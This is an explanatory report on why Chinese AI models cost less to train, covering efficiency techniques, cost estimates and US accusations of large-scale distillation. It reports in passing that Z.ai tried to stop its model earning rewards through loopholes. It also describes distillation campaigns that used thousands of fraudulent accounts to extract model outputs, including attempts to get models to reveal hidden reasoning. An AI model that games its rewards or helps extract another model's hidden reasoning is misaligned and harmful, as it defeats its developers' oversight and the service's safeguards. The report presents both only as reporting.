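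The training cost of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to estimate without knowing what share of its 2.8 trillion parameters is active for each token. If Moonshot activated between 2 and 5 percent of them and used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, pre-training would have cost between $18 million and $45 million. This range is a guess based on assumed inputs, but it would take quite unusual assumptions to reach several hundred million dollars.

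### Spending beyond the final run

DeepSeek had no outside investors to report to, so outsiders have to estimate its total spending. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* puts the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million, at least 90 times the $5.576 million figure for V3. The 2,048 chips used for V3 would account for only about $60 million, assuming $30,000 each. The V3 figure also excludes the work on multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method and one of the model's main innovations, which SemiAnalysis says took a whole team several months to develop.

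Money may not have been DeepSeek's main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on the sources of AI progress, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the real problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. A lab that can't get enough chips has to wait or run fewer experiments, and an assumed rent of $2 an hour doesn't account for that.

### American models on the same footing

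The largest American labs rarely publish what a training run costs. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but he gave no details.

Open-weight models allow a better comparison because their makers often publish the chip hours. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which rates that model's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many chip hours for V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek therefore got about as much computation out of each chip hour as Meta did, and needed fewer hours because it designed a model that required less computation. Apertus,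 a Swiss model in the *Buy versus Build an LLM* table, also got about as much computation per chip hour, with about twice V3's operations and twice its chip hours.

The same table shows that an American company has also trained a model cheaply. The final training run for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100 hours, a quarter fewer than V3's. OpenAI had the advantage of releasing its model about eight months later, and may also have used its bigger models to help train it.

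The best evidence for the closed models comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and price, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million.

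| Model | Operations | Chip hours | Final run at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Not published | 2.1 million | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, pre-training | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million (estimate) | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | $6 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million (estimate) | $16 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million | $62 million |
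| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 81 million (estimate) | Under $160 million |

The figure in the last row is an upper limit, and Kaplan added that many of the models used considerably less. It ​applies only to "most" models, so some may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had overestimated the compute used to train the Opus 4 models, and now suspects that Anthropic used about half as much hardware as previously estimated.

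Anthropic may not be typical of American labs either. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The research behind a model can be expensive even when the final training run is cheap. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and 机器之心 lists experiments and synthetic data among the uses of that computing power.

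### Do Chinese models cost a tenth as much to train?

The Swiss bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. Li (2026) reported the estimate in July in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*. Li gives several reasons for it but no calculation.

One reason is that some Chinese mixture-of-experts models activate at most about 10 percent of their parameters for each token, against an estimated 15 to 30 percent for some American models. V4 Pro activates 3 percent. But the American model gpt-oss activates about 4 percent, and the closed American labs don't publish their figures, so that estimate is hard to test. Li also cites chip utilisation of over 70 percent at leading Chinese providers, against 40 to 50 percent for the industry, but those figures are for serving users and have little bearing on training.

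Cheaper electricity, another of Li's reasons, can't explain much. An H800, with its share of the server and cooling, draws perhaps 1.3 kilowatts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the electricity price would save about 3 percent of the $2 hourly rent.

Timing also explains a good deal of the cost gap. Because methods improve, a lab in any country needs less computing power to train an equally good model later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year. An older projection from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also counts cheaper hardware, has the cost of a given capability falling about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years.

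V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, those five months alone would cut it by a factor of 2.1, which reduces the eleven-to-one ratio to about five to one. OpenAI's gpt-oss came out eight months after V3, so the same adjustment favors DeepSeek. If the two models were equally capable, it would turn OpenAI's small advantage into a DeepSeek advantage of about 2.5 to one.

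Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations is an upper limit that includes post-training. V4 Pro's pre-training alone took about a tenth of that, which matches UBS's estimate but may overstate the gap. If a comparable Claude model used half the limit, and post-training added 50% to V4 Pro's total, the ratio would fall to 3.4. Published estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from two to eight months. Correcting for a five-month lag would reduce the ratio to between 1.6 and 5, depending on whether the starting ratio is 3.4 or about 10.

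A fair estimate is therefore that a Chinese model costs between a fifth and two-thirds as much to train as an American model of equal ability and date. An unadjusted comparison of final training runs could give a tenth, and a comparison with the largest American models could give an even smaller fraction. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used about 30 times as much pre-training compute as V4 Pro, but the two models are not comparable. Some of the remaining saving might also come from distillation, in which case another company paid for part of the work.

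Even a tenfold difference in training cost would affect prices less than its size suggests, because a lab can spread the cost over every token the model processes. If a model processes 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, a $16 million training run adds 16 cents per million tokens and a $160 million run adds $1.60. At 1,000 trillion tokens, those figures fall to 1.6 cents and 16 cents. Chinese models together processed 119 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in one November week, so the cost of answering each request probably affects a popular model's price more than the cost of its final training run.

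## The techniques that cut training and running costs

Chinese labs have cut their costs mainly by building models that do less arithmetic for each token and keep less data in memory for each conversation. DeepSeek developed and published several of the best-known methods, and other labs have adopted some of them. Many of the other methods build on American research. These methods help explain why AI has become cheaper everywhere, but they probably explain only part of the cost gap between Chinese and American models.

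### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers; DeepSeek's V3 has 61. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. The feed-forward parts hold most of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides feed-forward parts into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

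V3 does this in all but its first three layers. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 more from which the software chooses. It first calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 256:

s = σ(u · e)

In this formula, u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, e is a list learned for that expert during training, and u · e is the sum of the products of their matching entries. σ is the function CAISI uses to turn a number into a probability. The software runs the eight highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Each token passes through 9 of a layer's 257 experts, or 3.5 percent. It uses a larger share of the whole model, 37 of 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent, because attention and the first three layers always run in full.

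Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all its weights for each token takes 394 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion. V3 needs over a third less arithmetic than the Qwen model, even though it has nine times as many weights.

The method works well only if the experts share the work fairly evenly. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. The usual remedy is a penalty during training for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, which the software adds to the expert's score before picking the experts with the highest totals. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises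 the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. An expert with a score of 0.62 and a bias of −0.05 therefore ranks below one with a score of 0.60 and no bias. The bias affects only the choice of experts, since the software weights their outputs by score alone. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this gave better results than relying on penalties, although DeepSeek kept a very small one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

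Larger models of this kind are harder to train. While DeepSeek was training V4, the model's error repeatedly jumped. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse, and found two remedies. One chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This adds about 20 percent to the training time while it is on, so the software switches it on only after a jump. The other caps certain values inside the experts. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* that it doesn't fully understand why either works.

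The savings also depend on having many users. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text with V3 had 320 chips. Each chip held one expert per layer, and 64 of the chips were reserved for the shared expert and copies of the most heavily used ones. This setup saves money only if enough requests arrive at once to keep all the experts in use. Zhao and colleagues note that V3 can run on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second. But even running nonstop for three years, that server would produce only about 1.9 billion tokens, so the hardware alone would cost over $5 per million tokens, almost nine times DeepSeek's off-peak output price for V4.1-Flash.

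### 8-bit arithmetic and hidden communication

Most labs have trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast and store them in half the memory, but 8-bit numbers are much less precise. The format DeepSeek used for V3 has only eight steps between one power of two and the next. It also covers a narrow range, so the software has to scale each set of numbers to fit, and one very large value can push the others in its set towards zero.

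DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value reduces accuracy only within its own group. It used groups of 128 for the values passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products. The software therefore moves the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. Some sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, stay in higher precision throughout.

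To test whether 8-bit training reduced quality, DeepSeek compared it with 16-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The prediction error differed by less than 0.25 percent, which is within the random variation between runs. DeepSeek now stores V4's expert weights as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips.

A mixture-of-experts model also has to move a lot of data, because a token's experts sit on different chips. In V3's training, moving data took about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that did the two in turn would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduler, DualPipe, that feeds batches of text through the chain of chips from both ends, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while the data for another is in transit.

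DualPipe needs two copies of the weights, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor units to handle traffic between chips. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because links between servers carry 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 within a server. For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into smaller waves, so a chip can process one wave while data for the next arrives. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times in some cases where delay matters most.

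These gains are real but easy to overstate, because V3's training run did only about as much computation per chip hour as that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 16-bit arithmetic on H100s. Llama had no experts to spread across servers, so 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication with computation seem mostly to have made up for V3's extra traffic and the H800's slower links.

### Latent attention

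The attention part of a layer contains many "heads", which detect different kinds of connection between tokens. For each token and head, the software calculates a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match best.

The keys and values for earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them. The cache grows with every token, and the chips have to read all of it to produce the next token. In long conversations, they often spend more time reading from memory than calculating.

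V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. With ordinary attention and two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need:

2 × 128 × 128 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes × 100,000 tokens ≈ 400 gigabytes

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single conversation would fill five of them.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with V2 in 2024. The software multiplies the 7,168 numbers that represent a token by a learned matrix, which compresses them to 512. It caches those 512, plus 64 that record the token's position, and all the heads share them. Each head has its own learned matrices for recovering its keys and values from the compressed version. The same conversation now needs:

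576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes × 100,000 tokens ≈ 7 gigabytes

One H800 could hold eleven such conversations if its memory held nothing else. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), a comparison of ways to shrink the cache, reports almost the same cache size per token for V2, which has one fewer layer.

The ratio of 57 overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because few large models use ordinary attention. Many use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight sets, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token.

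| Design | Numbers per layer | Layers | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's dimensions with ordinary attention | 32,768 | 61 | 400 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, grouped attention | 2,048 | 126 | 52 GB |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, grouped attention | 2,048 | 80 | 33 GB |
| V3's dimensions with grouped attention | 2,048 | 61 | 25 GB |
| V3 as built, latent attention | 576 | 61 | 7 GB |

Grouped attention would have cut V3's cache by a factor of 16, and latent attention cuts it by a further factor of 3.6. Quality is another reason to use the more complicated latent design. Grouped attention performs worse than ordinary attention, while latent attention performed better than ordinary attention in V2, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). For V3, DeepSeek claims only that latent attention's quality is comparable to ordinary attention's.

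A small cache also costs little to store. DeepSeek keeps V4's compressed entries on disk, and when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software loads the saved entries instead of processing the shared text again. This helps explain how DeepSeek can charge a fiftieth as much for cached input as for fresh input on V4.1-Flash.

### Sparse and compressed attention

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but the software still compares every new token with every earlier one. Processing a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

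*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a DeepSeek technical report, describes a way to skip most of the earlier tokens when computing attention. A small added component called the indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 2 percent of a 100,000-token text. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total work still grows with the square of the text's length. But the indexer has few heads and can run in 8-bit arithmetic, so each of its comparisons takes much less computation.

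DeepSeek added this to a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which earlier tokens the full attention relied on. Then it limited attention to the tokens the indexer selected and trained the model and indexer together on another 943.7 billion tokens. That is about 6 percent of the number of tokens used to pre-train V3, though each token costs more to process in longer texts.

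There is fairly good evidence that sparse attention does little harm to quality. DeepSeek found no substantial decline on its own tests, and users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, rated the versions with and without it about equally. On an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher.

V4 also reduces the number of entries by alternating two kinds of layer. The first merges every 4 tokens into one entry and then picks the most relevant entries (1,024 in V4 Pro). The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. At a million tokens, the first has 250,000 entries to choose from, and the second uses about 7,800. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

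At that length, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2 percent of the size that a common form of grouped attention would need. That form would take about 250 gigabytes in a model with V4 Pro's 61 layers, so V4 Pro needs about 5 gigabytes.

Merging tokens discards some detail about older text, as Raschka points out in an explanation of the design. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long texts. But in the fact-finding test that Mozilla cites, also at a million tokens, V4 Pro scored less than half as much as Gemini. Compression could well cause that kind of failure, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the scores can't show whether it did here.

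### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's training errors into changes to its weights. DeepSeek trained V3 with a standard one, AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight and adjusts each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, keeps only one running average per weight and adjusts a whole matrix of weights together. Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, and DeepSeek adopted it for most of V4.

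Each update starts with the matrix of changes that would reduce the error fastest. Muon shrinks its running total of earlier matrices by 5 percent, then adds the new one. The total is a sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength, and a few strong patterns can dominate it. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 so that weak patterns also affect the update.

Calculating the patterns directly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1 and then repeatedly applies a formula that needs only matrix multiplication. Its effect on a strength s is:

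new s = a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵

DeepSeek applies the formula eight times with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and to 0.99 after two. But these values overshoot, and a strength of 1 would fall to 0.70. DeepSeek therefore finishes with two rounds using a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which would bring 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00. The software then rescales the result and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights.

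DeepSeek says the Muon optimiser makes training faster and more stable. How much it saves probably depends on how well the lab had tuned AdamW, the older optimiser. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, in training agents, Muon tolerated larger steps than AdamW and improved success late in training. But Muon's results were inconsistent at the lower step size, and careful tuning of AdamW narrowed the difference. Muon can also make it harder to balance the load among the experts in a model's first expert layer, according to the title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

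Kimi K2 needed an extra safeguard, QK-Clip, to stop attention scores from growing out of control. V4 doesn't use it because its attention layers already rescale the queries and keys before comparing them.

### Group relative policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a correct answer deserves more credit on a hard question than on an easy one, so a raw reward isn't very informative. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict the reward and gives credit for doing better than predicted. The second model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power.

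*DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced the second model with an average. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that experiment, and the software scores them all. The credit for answer i, called its advantage, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, mean(r) is the group's average reward and std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 16 of the 64 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 48 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for straying too far from the starting model keep the training stable.

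Training this way on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. But if all 64 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the lab's spending on those answers is wasted. The method also gives a pointless step in a correct answer the same credit as the decisive one.

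By V3.2, DeepSeek had stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Under the original formula, a lone correct answer among 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer to a question the model gets right half the time. Without the division, the advantages are 0.98 and 0.5, so rare successes have much less influence.

Mixture of experts causes another difficulty here because labs usually generate the answers with fast inference software and adjust the weights with separate training software. Small differences between the two can send the same token to different experts, and training then changes weights that weren't used to produce the answer. DeepSeek now records which experts the inference software used and makes the training software use the same ones, a step it calls crucial for stability.

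### What post-training did for GLM-5.3

Developers can also save money by training an expensive base model further instead of replacing it. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) described the model as a bet that post-training could improve coding and cybersecurity without a larger base. According to KrASIA, which reported Z.ai's scores, GLM-5.3 has the same 743-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training.

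| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam (agent tasks) | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Z.ai also claims a 50 percent improvement on its in-house coding test. Independent results show a smaller gain. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, seven points above GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

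Z.ai mostly increased the number and realism of its training environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model attempts tasks. Constellation Research quotes the company as aiming to make them "less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work". In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning engineer's training system had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output was no worse.

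Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it used AI agents to build them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was possible and then scored the attempts. Z.ai built the grader without showing it the reference solution. The grader's scores counted only after it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai also tried to stop the model from earning rewards through loopholes.

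With this training method, the model learns from one attempt at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch. That suits long tasks, where the slowest attempt in a batch could hold up all the others. The software also splits the records of long attempts into condensed segments, so the model can learn from work too long to process in one piece.

GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters. If Z.ai pre-trained the base on about 30 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4, pre-training another base of the same size would have cost about $12 million at the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3. Z.ai avoided that cost, but the extra post-training may have used up much of the saving. The average cost to customers per task on the Artificial Analysis index also rose from $0.44 to $0.68. GLM-5.3 remains weak on general knowledge, which a model learns mostly in pre-training.

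### How much of the cost gap the methods explain

The strongest evidence that these methods matter comes from comparing DeepSeek's models with one another. V4 Flash outscored the older V3.2 in DeepSeek's tests with only about a third as many active parameters. DeepSeek credits the design, along with better data and training. V4 Flash can't be compared with closed American models in the same way, because the leading American labs don't publish their designs.

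Public information suggests that Chinese and American developers share these methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss activates almost as small a share of its parameters as V4 Pro does. Nvidia's recent open models, Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, are also mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's published work for the cap on values that helped stabilise V4's training and for a refinement to its attention mechanism. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Arcee, cites Muon and Kimi K2.

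Published methods also spread quickly. DeepSeek had released its first model with sparse attention by September 2025, and by February 2026 Z.ai had used the method in GLM-5 to cut training and running costs, according to *GLM-5* (2026). A closed American lab can copy a Chinese method just as easily while keeping its own improvements secret. At the pace of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a technique that halves the cost of training gives a lab a head start of less than five months.

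Cheaper tokens also save less if a model needs more of them. On programming contest problems, V3.2 used an average of 42,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro used 22,000 and got a better rating. An experimental version of V3.2, allowed to reason for longer, almost matched Gemini but used 77,000. DeepSeek acknowledges that this version is much less efficient with tokens, and the company set stricter limits on the standard model to control costs.

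These methods could account for much of the low cost of training a Chinese model, but probably for less of its cost advantage over an American model of the same ability and date. Better engineering could explain some of that advantage, but so could distillation, and nobody outside the American labs can separate the two. The methods are an even weaker explanation for price differences, because a price also depends on how much profit the seller wants.

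### Whether chip scarcity forced the efficiency

A popular explanation for these techniques is that US export controls left Chinese labs short of chips and forced them to be efficient. DeepSeek's account of V3 gives this some support. Zhao and colleagues write that the team fitted each design decision to the limits of its hardware, and they contrast their 2,048 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands at companies such as Google and Meta. V3 sends each token to at most four servers because the links between servers are slow. DeepSeek also wrote some of its communication code in low-level instructions for Nvidia chips, difficult work that a lab with faster links might have skipped.

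Some of that work is useful on any hardware. With V4, DeepSeek advised chip designers that faster links bring diminishing returns once communication can finish while the chips are computing.

But the more general methods don't depend on a shortage of chips. Google researchers did much of the early work on mixture of experts, and Muon didn't come from a Chinese lab. A smaller cache or less arithmetic per token saves money for any lab, however many chips it has. American labs value computing power highly too, as Kaplan's comments show.

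The complaint from DeepSeek's chief executive about the export ban suggests that the Chinese labs also wanted more and better chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening, and gave too little computing power for post-training as one of three reasons. It had raised its spending on reinforcement learning to over 10 percent of the cost of pre-training, saw steady gains as it did so, and expected more computing power to bring further improvement.

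DeepSeek's engineers describe several of their inventions as workarounds. On each H800, 20 processor units handle traffic and can't do useful arithmetic, so DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for that job. It called its fix for the H800's imprecise addition a compromise. Zhao and colleagues calculate that slow links between chips would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even in ideal conditions. The theoretical limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 chips with much faster links.

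Chip scarcity probably shaped the parts of DeepSeek's work that deal with slow links between chips, and it may have made efficiency more urgent. It is much less likely to have produced all of the lab's methods. Nothing in DeepSeek's reports suggests that the lab would have done worse with more chips, which it could have used to train larger models or run more experiments with the same methods.

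## Training on the outputs of American models

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also help explain the low cost of Chinese models. American labs and security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, in breach of the labs' terms of service. There is good evidence that Chinese developers train on American outputs. It is much less clear how much their progress depends on this, but distillation seems to be a useful shortcut rather than the main cause of that progress.

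### Two forms of distillation

Suppose a strong model, the teacher, reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 as the next token, Sydney 0.07 and all other tokens 0.03 between them. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the weaker model, or student, learns to match all of these probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

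−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. From this one example, the student learns that Canberra is the likely answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than most other words.

The second form needs only the teacher's written answers. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student trains on that word as it would on any other text, reducing only −log q(Canberra). The answer doesn't include the probability the teacher gave to "Sydney", so the student needs more examples to learn as much.

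A paid service sends its customers text and at most a few of the probabilities behind it. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of a closed model therefore can't use the first form. A lab can still use it with its own models or with an open-weight teacher, because it can run those models itself.

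The most valuable answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls reasoning the most expensive capability to build. American labs often hide the reasoning from customers, so distillers try to get the model to reveal or reconstruct it.

### What distillation saves

Chinese researchers have openly described using this method on a small scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. A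 former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused repeatedly.

Much of the saving is in expert labour. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire specialists who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Suppose an expert charges $50 for each worked answer. A million answers, roughly the size of a first fine-tuning set, would cost $50 million. A model that used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per answer, at $15 per million tokens, could produce the same number for $150,000 to $375,000. These prices are assumptions, but the model would still be far cheaper if either price were off by a factor of ten.

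A strong model can also grade the answers of the model being trained, write practice tasks and clean up other training data, which saves a lab some trial and error. The strong model runs on the American company's chips, so a lab with too few of its own can in effect buy computing power. Lambert thinks this is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

But distillation doesn't replace pre-training. Lambert estimates that the two largest distillation campaigns Anthropic has described in detail yielded 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. Distillation can't replace most of reinforcement learning either, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at that stage. A lab that distills still needs chips, training software and realistic practice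 environments.

Copying answers can also make the student model worse, which Lambert says happens unexpectedly with some teacher models. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the most capable one.

### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to the law and policy site Just Security. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

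The American labs gave more detail in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had used intermediaries to disguise its access. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account, describing over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column below uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for each lab.

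| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic traced the traffic to the three labs through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

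Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic both competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for chip export controls. But its account is specific and fits what Chinese researchers have published about their own methods.

The US government then took up the complaint. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained the model on Fable's outputs.

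On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They did not say that Beijing directed it, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

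The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost about $22,000 to $56,000, or at most 1 percent of that figure. DeepSeek may have spent more on other American models, and Anthropic doesn't say which DeepSeek model the exchanges were for, but the data probably cost little. The omission matters more if the cost includes what American labs spent to develop their models' abilities.

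### The replies

US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A Chinese embassy spokesman later dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

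Distillation is standard practice. American labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some train on the outputs of Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. That was lawful because Kimi is an open model.

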